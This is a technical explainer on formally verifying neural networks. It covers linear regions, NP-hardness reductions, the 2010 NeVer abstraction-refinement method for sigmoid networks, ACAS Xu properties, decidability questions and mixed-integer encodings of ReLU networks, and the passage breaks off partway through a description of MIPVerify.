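# Formal verification of neural networks since 2010: partition refinement, constraint solving, abstract interpretation and repair

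## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means using a computer program to prove that every input in a given set produces an acceptable output. If some input doesn't, the program should find one. The field draws on machine learning and automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that builds programs for proving and refuting logical statements. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), traces the first attempts to the early 2000s, mostly for avionics, and treats a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who also co-wrote the survey, as the real start. Interest grew after 2014, when researchers showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could make an accurate network give a wrong answer.

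### From weights to linear regions

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. The input layer holds numbers such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias to get its weighted input, z. It then applies an activation function to z and passes the result to the next layer. Any further hidden layers do the same with the values from the layer before, and the output layer usually outputs z without applying an activation function. Verification treats the weights and biases chosen during training as fixed.

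Without activation functions, the whole network would be a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) and easy to check. Older networks, including those of the 2010 paper, mostly use the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Most later work concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z). Its graph has two straight pieces, which correspond to the two phases of a ReLU neuron. The neuron is active when z ≥ 0 and its output is z, and inactive when z ≤ 0 and its output is 0. A neuron is unstable if some inputs in the set make it active and others make it inactive. A linear region is a set of inputs on which no neuron changes phase, so the network is an affine function there.

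A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand, and it serves as the example network from here on:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both between −1 and 1.

Each hidden neuron's weighted input ranges from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. They change phase along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, the diagonals of the input square. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, which are the linear regions.

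| Region of the square | First neuron | Second neuron | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right triangle | active | active | 2·x1 | 2, along the edge x1 = 1 |
| Top triangle | active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| Bottom triangle | inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| Left triangle | inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum over the square is therefore 2.

### The verification query

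A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a required property P of the outputs. The problem is to determine whether f(x) satisfies P for every x in X. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) writes the query as the triple (f, X, P). From here on, the query for the example network has the square as its input set and y ≤ 2.5 as its property, which holds with a margin of 0.5.

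Most solvers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates P. They collect the constraints a counterexample must satisfy: the limits on x1 and x2, the equations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the equation y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), and the negated property y > 2.5. If some assignment of numbers satisfies all of these, the solver returns "sat" (satisfiable), and the assignment contains the counterexample. If none does, it returns "unsat", and the property holds. If the example's property were y ≤ 1.5 instead, the solver would return sat, and one counterexample would be (1, 0), where y = 2.

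Tools exchange such queries in a common file format, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file lists the constraints on inputs and outputs, and the network is stored in a separate file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of the format did not specify what kind of numbers a query is about. Deployed networks run in finite-precision floating-point arithmetic, while solvers often treat the numbers as real.

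A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they analyse an over-approximation, a simpler object that allows every behaviour of the real network and possibly more. In the example network, each hidden neuron taken alone can output at most 2, so y can be at most 4. That bound is correct and takes very little computation, but it is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, so a verifier that relied on it would return "unknown".

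Testing can settle a query in one direction only. A test that fails is a counterexample. A test that passes covers one input, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, and leaves the rest of the set open. Nor does the shape of a ReLU network rule out trouble between the tested points. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build the function

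[ReLU(x − a + δ) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ)] / δ,

which is zero everywhere except within δ of the point a, where it climbs to 1. However dense the tests, some choice of a and δ puts the spike between them. Digital inputs are finite in number, but that rarely helps: if each pixel of a 28×28 grey image may move up or down by one brightness level or stay put, there are 3^784 variants, about 10^374.

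### Two kinds of property

Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network δ-locally-robust at a point x if it assigns x and x′ the same label whenever no coordinate of x′ differs from that of x by more than δ. The input set is then a box around x, and the property requires the original label to keep the highest score throughout the box. A counterexample is an input in the box for which another label scores higher. Researchers can specify local robustness without knowing what the network is for, which explains much of its popularity. It is a weak guarantee, however, because it covers only the inputs near one point, and the network may give all of them the same wrong label.

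Katz and colleagues tested one network's robustness at five arbitrary points, using five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1 at each. The network was robust for every δ at three of the points. At the other two, it was robust up to 0.025 but had counterexamples at 0.05 and above. They also defined a global version, which puts two copies of the network side by side and requires close inputs to produce close outputs everywhere in the input space. This doubles the number of neurons, and the search is no longer confined to a small box. They could prove global robustness only for small networks.

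The other standard kind of property is an input-output rule, which states what a particular network should do in a particular situation. Writing one requires knowledge of the application. The usual benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes and worried about fitting it into certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

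The system works from seven quantities: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers trained a separate network for each combination of nine fixed time values and five previous advisories, 45 in total. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

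Earlier certification work on such systems relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault in a continuous function. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten rules and checked them with their solver, Reluplex, which splits a ReLU into its two phases only when necessary. Five of the rules show the range of outcomes.

| Rule | Situation | Required output | Answer in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
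| φ1 | Intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | unsat on 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
| φ2 | Same as φ1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | unsat on 1 network, sat on 35 |
| φ3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, flying towards the aircraft | "Clear of conflict" does not have the best score | unsat on 42 networks |
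| φ7 | Large vertical separation, any angle, nearly any speed | Never a strong turn | timeout on 1 network |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | sat on 1 network |

The solver found counterexamples to two rules. For φ8, it found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. For φ2, the rule was at fault. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even for far-away intruders, and on reflection this was judged acceptable. A proof covers only the rule as written, so the 42 unsat answers for φ3 establish only that these networks never rate "clear of conflict" best in that kind of head-on encounter. Proving that aircraft following the advisories will miss each other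 would also require a model of how aircraft fly.

### Why the problem is hard

A query is easy to answer inside one linear region. The network is affine there and the region has flat faces, so solving a linear program (maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which computers do efficiently) gives the largest output. A complete verifier could therefore solve one linear program for each combination of phases. The example network has four combinations, but an ACAS Xu network with 300 unstable neurons has 2^300, about 2 × 10^90.

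Most of these combinations do not occur for any input. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d) on the number of linear regions, for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer but not the input layer) and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound is 50^30, or roughly 10^51, ignoring constant factors. This is far below 10^90 but still too many regions to enumerate.

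Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm is likely to work for every network. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

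The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small groups of neurons ("gadgets") do the logic:

- Negation: 1 − x turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- Clause: 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), where the q's are the three literals. If all are 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is exactly 1, however many literals are true.
- Conjunction: y is the sum of the clause outputs. With m clauses, y = m exactly when every clause is true.

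*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the formula (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D). With B and C true and A and D false, the literals in the three clauses add up to 2, 2 and 1. Each clause gadget outputs 1, so y = 3 and the formula is satisfied. With all four variables false, the first clause outputs 0, so y is only 2.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, and this opens a loophole. Set every variable to ½. Then every literal is ½, every clause adds up to 1.5, and y = m for any formula at all, including contradictory ones. The query has to force the inputs to 0 or 1, and linear constraints on the inputs alone cannot do that. Katz and colleagues added a gadget for each input,

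ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

with ε a very small number, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this holds only for x within ε of 0 or of 1. The claim is wrong, as Sälzer and Lange pointed out: at x = ½ both terms are zero, which the requirement allows, so the gadget excludes nothing. Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later version. Sälzer and Lange's own repair is exact:

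ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

The first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so the expression is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The query restricts the inputs to [0, 1], and an input is a violation if all these gadgets output 0 and y = m. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

This makes verification at least as hard as 3-SAT. Showing that it is in NP also requires a short proof for every sat answer. A counterexample can serve as that proof if its description is short, but the 2017 proof did not show that such a counterexample always exists. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap by guessing the phases of the neurons instead of the input. Fixing the phases leaves a linear program, and a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution with a short description. No such short proof is known for unsat answers in general.

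### From the worst case to real networks

The problem is NP-hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). Froese and colleagues show that it remains NP-hard with a single input if the network may be arbitrarily deep. For a fixed number of layers, they show that enumerating all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (that 3-SAT takes exponential time).

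The hardness of verification probably does not depend on weights lining up exactly as in the gadgets above. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) added a little random noise to every weight and bias. The construction starts from formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment, so the gap between the safe and unsafe outputs grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion, but at a lower rate if the noise is small enough, so it almost never changes the answer. If a sound and complete verifier were fast on average over the noise for every starting network, it would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP, which few theorists expect to exist.

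All of these results concern worst-case networks. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not imply anything about running times on trained networks, and that fast algorithms remain possible when, for example, few neurons are unstable. This is because only the phases need guessing in Sälzer and Lange's argument, so a query with k unstable neurons takes at most 2^k linear programs, however many stable neurons there are. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that once the solver had fixed the phases of about 10% of the neurons, the resulting bounds determined the phases of all the others.

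How much this helps depends heavily on the input set, because enlarging the box can add unstable neurons but never remove them. At one of the five robustness points, Reluplex proved the property in 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 but took 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1 on the same network. It could not settle rule φ7, whose input set covers nearly every situation an aircraft could meet, on a network of only 300 neurons.

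## The 2010 algorithm: cutting the sigmoid into intervals and refining them

NeVer, short for "Neural networks Verifier", is the tool that Pulina and Tacchella presented in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). It handles networks with one hidden layer of m sigmoid neurons and a single output:

ν(x) = c1·σ(z1) + … + cm·σ(zm) + d.

Here σ is the sigmoid, zj is the weighted input of hidden neuron j, the c's are the output weights and d is the output bias. The property always requires the output to lie between two thresholds, l and h, for every input in a given box. Typical examples are bounds on the reach of a robot arm and on the dose of a drug.

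### Covering the curve with boxes

The sigmoid contains an exponential, which solvers for linear constraints cannot handle. NeVer replaces the curve with a chain of rectangles that contains it. The slope of the sigmoid at z is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), a product of two numbers that add up to 1, so it is never more than 1/4. Over any stretch of width p, the curve therefore rises by at most p/4:

0 ≤ σ(z + p) − σ(z) ≤ p/4.

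NeVer cuts the z-axis at the multiples of p. Over the piece from kp to (k+1)p, it draws a box from height σ(kp) to σ(kp) + p/4. (The printed definition omits the factor p inside σ, which must be a slip, because without it the boxes would miss the curve.) Two long boxes cover the tails, where the sigmoid is within p/4 of 0 or of 1.

With p = 0.5, each box is 0.125 high and the tails begin at about z = ±1.95. Between 0 and 0.5 the curve rises from 0.5 to 0.622, so it nearly fills its box. Between 1 and 1.5 it rises by only 0.086, leaving about a third of the height unused. Using σ((k+1)p) as the top of each box would have given a tighter bound that was just as safe, since the sigmoid always increases.

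Each box becomes one constraint, in which sj stands for the output of neuron j:

if kp ≤ zj < (k+1)p, then σ(kp) ≤ sj ≤ σ(kp) + p/4.

NeVer computes the values σ(kp) in advance, so the sigmoid part of the query contains only fixed numbers and linear inequalities. The rest of the query is linear too: the limits on the inputs, the equations for the zj, the output c1·s1 + … + cm·sm + d, and the negated property (output below l or above h). NeVer passes the query to HySAT, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied.

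### The loop

NeVer begins by training a network on the examples it receives. It then repeats these steps:

1. Build the boxed constraints for the current p and run HySAT on them.
2. If HySAT returns unsat, report that the network is safe and stop.
3. If HySAT returns sat, take the interval it gives for each input, and run the real network on the midpoints.
4. If the real output is outside [l, h], report that the network is unsafe and stop.
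5. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Divide p by a fixed number, the refinement rate, and return to step 1.

The midpoints are needed because HySAT works with intervals rather than single numbers. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) describes how HySAT's successor, iSAT, searches. The solver picks a variable, splits its interval in two and continues with one half. It then works through the constraints in both directions, removing values that cannot be part of a solution from every interval. If an interval becomes empty, the solver backtracks and tries another half. The search often ends with a candidate, a small box that may contain a solution. NeVer tests only the centre of that box, so it can miss a real violation nearby, but this only adds another round and never produces a false proof.

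The same loop works on the example network. The slope of a ReLU is at most 1, so a box of width p needs height p instead of the sigmoid's p/4. The query is whether y ≤ 2.5 on the whole square. The loop starts with p = 1 and halves p after each spurious counterexample.

| p | Largest y the boxes allow | Solver's answer | Check on the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | sat, for example at (1, 0) | y = 2, spurious |
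| 0.5 | 3 | sat, for example at (1, 0) | y = 2, spurious |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | unsat | not needed: property proved |

At (1, 0), both weighted inputs equal 1. In the first round they fall in the box from 1 to 2, where the constraints let each neuron output as much as 2. With p = 0.25, each neuron can exceed its true output by at most 0.25, and the true sum never exceeds 2. The proof relies on the solver keeping the linear equations, from which it can derive z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2. Bounding each neuron separately would still give a bound of 4, however narrow the boxes.

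### Why "safe" carries over to the real network

Suppose that the real network has a counterexample x*. Running the network on x* gives a weighted input zj and an output σ(zj) for every neuron. Each σ(zj) lies inside the box above zj, because the boxes contain the whole curve. These values therefore satisfy every constraint that NeVer gave to the solver, including the negated property. A correct solver cannot return unsat when such values exist, so an unsat result means that the real network is safe. Pulina and Tacchella prove the same thing using abstract interpretation, a general theory of safe approximation for programs.

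An unsat answer proves that the real network is safe, while a sat answer may be spurious, but the size of the boxes limits the error. Let C be the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. For any input, each sj and the true σ(zj) lie in the same box, so the boxed output differs from the real one by at most C·p/4. If the real outputs all stay at least δ away from both thresholds, spurious counterexamples are impossible once p is below 4δ/C. The loop must then end in a proof, as long as the solver answers the boxed query exactly.

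The loop is not guaranteed to finish on an unsafe network, because the solver could keep returning inputs whose real outputs are just within the bounds while the real violations lie elsewhere. Testing the real network on an ever finer grid of inputs alongside the loop would solve this, because the network is continuous and the grid would eventually hit any region where the output crosses a threshold. Neither method would ever finish in the one remaining case, where the largest output is exactly h or the smallest is exactly l.

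Reducing p can also move the sigmoid's limits outside the old ones, although Pulina and Tacchella state that a smaller p always gives limits inside them. This happens with their own refinement rate of 1.1, because the new boxes cross the boundaries of the old ones. At z = 0.46 and p = 0.5, the sigmoid's upper limit is 0.625. One refinement reduces p to about 0.455, a new box begins just before z = 0.46, and the upper limit there rises to about 0.725. A spurious counterexample can therefore return after a refinement. Neither the soundness proof nor the bound of C·p/4 depends on their claim.

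### The robot-arm experiment

The test case was a Unimate PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm with six joints. The network had to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis from the six joint angles. Pulina and Tacchella generated 141 training examples with a simulator, all with positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range they considered safe. They wanted a guarantee that the network's predictions would also stay within that range.

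The network had three hidden neurons and trained in 0.64 seconds. It was good by the usual standards: when they repeatedly left out one example, retrained and predicted the missing one, the root-mean-square error was 0.024 metres and the largest error was 0.123 metres. They then ran NeVer with p = 0.5 and a refinement rate of 1.1, widening the range until it was safe, then looking for the tightest range they could prove.

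| Range (metres) | Answer | Rounds | Total time (s) | HySAT's share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 | 5.66 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 | 4.99 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The tightest range NeVer proved, ±0.575 metres, is 64% wider than the desired one. NeVer reports "unsafe" only after the real network has broken the limit, so some joint angles do push the prediction past 0.55 metres, and coarse boxes can't explain the gap. The network's most extreme output is between 0.55 and 0.575 metres in magnitude, far outside the safe range.

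For one input that HySAT returned, the network predicted 0.484 metres where the simulator gave 0.17 metres, an error more than twice the largest one found in cross-validation. Pulina and Tacchella then used such inputs as extra training data to repair the network.

The two queries on either side of the true limit were the hardest, as the bound of C·p/4 would suggest, because a smaller margin requires narrower boxes. By the eleventh round for ±0.575, p had fallen to about 0.19. For ±0.6, the initial boxes were enough.

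Pulina and Tacchella tried starting with narrow boxes instead of refining wide ones, using the easy range of ±0.65. The number of boxes in the table follows from the definition of the boxes, and the other figures are Pulina and Tacchella's measurements.

| p | Boxes per neuron | Variables in HySAT's encoding | Clauses | HySAT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | about 180 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 s |
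| 0.005 | about 2,700 | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 s (27 hours) |

All three runs proved the same property, so the extra precision was unnecessary. The first tenfold cut in p made the solver more than 200 times slower, and the second more than 3,000 times slower. The encoding grew much less. A likely reason for the slowdown is the number of ways to assign a box to each of the three neurons: about a thousand for p = 0.5, six million for p = 0.05 and 20 billion for p = 0.005. The solver can rule out many combinations at once, but their number still grows with the cube of the number of boxes, and each additional neuron raises the exponent by one. These results are a strong reason to start with a coarse partition. They also show how poorly the method scaled, since the network had only three hidden neurons.

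### What NeVer partitions

In counterexample-guided refinement, an established technique for verifying programs and hardware, the verifier analyses each spurious counterexample to find where its model needs more detail. NeVer instead responds to a spurious counterexample by reducing p, which narrows the boxes of every neuron along the whole curve. Pulina and Tacchella therefore called their method "counterexample triggered" abstraction-refinement. Yang and colleagues later described it as the first method for neural networks based on "partition-refinement", a term that fits because the boxes partition the z-axis into intervals.

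Later verifiers partition other things. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes two ways to split a problem in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou can cut the input set into smaller boxes and solve each as a separate query. For the example network, it might cut the square along x1 = 0 into two rectangles. It can also split on the phase of a neuron, assuming first that z1 ≥ 0 and then that z1 ≤ 0, which cuts the same square along a diagonal.

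*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) partitions the neurons into groups and merges each group into one neuron. Refinement splits a group up again. NeVer divides only the domain of the activation function, not the input set or the network, and gives the solver all of the pieces as alternatives in a single query.

### Larger networks and other solvers

Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compared the leading SMT solvers on queries of this kind, since a better solver than HySAT might have made the method practical. Besides output ranges, they also checked local versions of the property and how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. None of the solvers of the time got beyond about 20 hidden neurons when given the whole network as a single formula. Leofante and colleagues likewise put the limit of these early attempts at tens of neurons.

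Approximating the sigmoid by boxes may have been part of the problem. Grundt and colleagues compared three ways of giving a sigmoid to iSAT. In the first, they approximated it by boxes of width 0.5 between −8 and 8. In the second, they expressed it with the solver's built-in exponential, as 1 = s·(1 + exp(−z)). In the third, they added a rule to the solver that computes the range of s directly from the range of z, and vice versa, rounding outwards so that no solution is lost.

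Both exact encodings clearly outperformed the boxes, and the new rule was always at least as fast as the built-in exponential. The advantage over the boxes makes sense because the solver already splits intervals wherever the search requires it, whereas the boxes impose the same grid everywhere. The comparison used a fixed box width, so it does not test NeVer's strategy of starting with coarse boxes and refining them.

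Solvers that accept exponentials are still limited in the size of network they can verify. *Verifying Neural Networks with Non-Linear SMT Solvers* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2023) revisited the question for image-recognition networks. In the same year, the best such solvers still had only limited success verifying networks with these activation functions on benchmarks built from an electric motor's sensor data.

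Another criticism concerned the property. decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post, called an output range "a bit boring" and doubted that the method would scale beyond its tiny network. The doubt about scale was justified. The range property is less restrictive than it looks, as Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) show in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. They turn any logical combination of linear conditions on the outputs into a single threshold on one output, by adding a few neurons to the network. If two conditions have the form a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, for example, then

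−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0

holds exactly when both are true. The extra neurons come after the original outputs, though, so the result no longer has the single hidden layer that NeVer requires.

### Can any algorithm verify sigmoid networks exactly?

For ReLU networks, a complete verifier can always fall back on checking every combination of phases. A sigmoid has no phases, so it is not obvious that verification is decidable (that some algorithm can answer every query correctly in finite time) for sigmoid networks.

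Pulina and Tacchella justified their boxes partly on the ground that theories with functions such as the sigmoid are undecidable, but this has not been proved for the exponential function, which the sigmoid uses. Alfred Tarski proved that statements about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication and comparison. They become undecidable if the exponential and sine functions are both added. Whether they stay decidable with only the exponential added has been an open question since Tarski posed it in the 1950s.

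A verifier can replace s = σ(z) with the equation s·(exp(z) + 1) = exp(z), which turns a query about a sigmoid network into a statement about real numbers with exponentials. If all such statements are decidable, so is verification. *Verisig* (2018) introduced a tool for checking systems with neural-network controllers and used this translation to show that exact verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture in number theory would rule out unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. The paper also proves, without the conjecture, that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. NeVer's networks are of this kind, so for them the obstacle is mainly the amount of computation required.

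Isac and colleagues proved a converse. An algorithm that could verify every network built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh (a rescaled sigmoid running from −1 to 1) and NLReLU neurons would also solve Tarski's problem. NLReLU is the less common function ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The key step is to recover the logarithm from these functions. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

The three terms on the left are ln x − ln(1 − x), −ln(1 + x) + ln(1 − x), and ln(1 + x), which sum to ln x. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x.

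We can then define multiplication using logarithms, since c = a·b is the same as ln c = ln a + ln b for positive numbers, and the other signs can be handled case by case. We can also use logarithms to define the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Earlier work in logic had shown that being able to decide statements with this restricted exponential is enough to decide statements with the full one.

The equivalence therefore covers networks that may mix all four functions. For networks with only sigmoid neurons, a positive answer to Tarski's problem is known to make verification decidable, but a negative answer would not by itself show that verification is undecidable. Isac and colleagues left a version without NLReLU for future work. Tarski's problem was still open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described the decidability of the reals with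 exponentials as a conjecture.

For a range property, the difficulty arises only when a network's output touches a threshold exactly, which is the one case where neither NeVer's loop nor a grid search can finish. If the verifier may also answer "yes" when the output comes within some small ε of the threshold, this difficulty disappears, and the problem is decidable and NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks, according to earlier work that Isac and colleagues cite.

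## Encoding a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

A ReLU is linear within each phase, so it does not need a chain of boxes like the sigmoid's. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers, can express the choice between the phases. Industrial planners had used MILPs for decades, so powerful commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX already existed.

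### Four inequalities and one binary variable

Take an unstable neuron with weighted input z and output h = ReLU(z). Suppose that z stays between l and u for every input in the set, with l < 0 < u. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, then h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. Since h ≥ z, z cannot be positive, and the neuron is inactive. The last inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds because h = 0 and z ≥ l.

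If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h = z. Since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative, and the neuron is active. The inequality h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ u, which holds anyway. When z = 0, either value of a is possible and gives h = 0.

The constants u and −l are just large enough to switch off an inequality that should not apply. Optimisation textbooks call such a constant M, hence the name "big-M encoding". A stable neuron needs no binary variable, so the program contains only h = z if l ≥ 0, or h = 0 if u ≤ 0.

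Two groups published similar encodings in 2017, with coarser constants. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used a single "sufficiently large" M for the whole network. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart. Gurobi took under a second to find a state near the left end of the track in which the network pushed the cart the wrong way. They also added a little slack to the equations between layers, because rounding errors could otherwise make a reachable output look unreachable.

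*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) gives each neuron its own big-M constant and computes the smallest total change that can make a network's label uncertain, over all the inputs that the network classifies confidently. This is harder than checking local robustness, and it took 37 minutes for one network with 70 hidden neurons, even with heavy parallelisation.

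### The triangle relaxation

A MILP solver begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For a given z, the limit u·a rises as a increases, while the limit z − l·(1 − a) falls, because l is negative. The largest possible h is therefore where the two limits meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

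Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this inequality defines a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used this triangle directly, without the variable a. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no valid linear constraint on z and h alone can tighten it. It can still be loose for several neurons together, because it ignores how their inputs depend on one another.

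In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the triangle gives h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two limits gives

y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This is better than the bound of 4 from treating the neurons separately, but it does not prove y ≤ 2.5. At (1, 0), for instance, the relaxation lets each neuron output 1.5 instead of 1, with a = 3/4. The solver must now force the binary variables to whole values, which it does by branch and bound:

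| Linear program | Largest y |
|---|---|
| a1 and a2 both between 0 and 1 | 3 |
| a1 = 0, a2 between 0 and 1 | 2 |
| a1 = 1, a2 between 0 and 1 | 3 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 0 | 2 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | 2 |

The solver does not need to split the case a1 = 0 further because its bound is already below 2.5. The three remaining cases all give 2, the true maximum, so the integer program proves the property.

MILP solvers also add cutting planes, which are constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional ones violate. One cutting plane for the example is h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1. The two sides are equal at the corners of the square, and the left side is a convex function of the inputs, so it cannot exceed the linear right side anywhere in the square. Adding this constraint lowers the bound from 3 to 2 without branching.

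### Why tight bounds matter

The limits l and u have to be correct, or the program might exclude real behaviour of the network and "prove" a false property. They may be loose, but loose limits make the program harder to solve in two ways.

The first drawback of loose limits is extra binary variables. Suppose the example's input set is smaller, with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25. Both weighted inputs are then at least 0.25, so both neurons are active and the network is y = 2·x1. If the limits on the weighted inputs were loose enough to include negative values, the program would need two binary variables to describe the same function.

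Loose limits also enlarge the triangle. Cheng and colleagues used M = 10,000 for every neuron as a naive baseline. In the example network, that value would raise the relaxation's bound on y from 3 to 10,001. The integer program would still give the right answer in exact arithmetic, but a large M magnifies rounding errors. If a solver accepted a = 0.00001 as 0, an inactive neuron could output 0.1.

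Cheng and colleagues first computed smaller constants by interval arithmetic, which bounds each neuron from the bounds on the layer before. This cut the time for one digit-recognition query from 478 to 187 seconds but raised it for another from 517 to 764. They then computed each neuron's bounds by solving a small MILP over the preceding layers, and set the solver to branch on early layers first. With these changes, one query on a network with 200 hidden neurons took 66 seconds, whereas it had timed out after an hour with both simpler methods. Two other queries on that network still timed out, and some easy queries became much slower.

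Ehlers tightened the bounds by including the negated property in the linear programs. In the example, a counterexample must have y > 2.5. The relaxation allows y to be at most x1 + 2, so x1 must be above 0.5, and neither weighted input can be below −0.5. With l = −0.5, the triangle becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4. The sum of the two outputs is then at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which never exceeds 2.4, so the proof rules out a counterexample without branching.

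### MIPVerify

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built the verifier MIPVerify around a cheap way to find good bounds. For a ReLU, they noted, there is no point in refining a bound once the neuron's phase is certain. MIPVerify therefore works through the network layer by layer, as follows:

1. Bound the neuron's weighted input by interval arithmetic.
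2. If the upper bound is at most 0 or the lower bound is at least 0, record the phase and move on.
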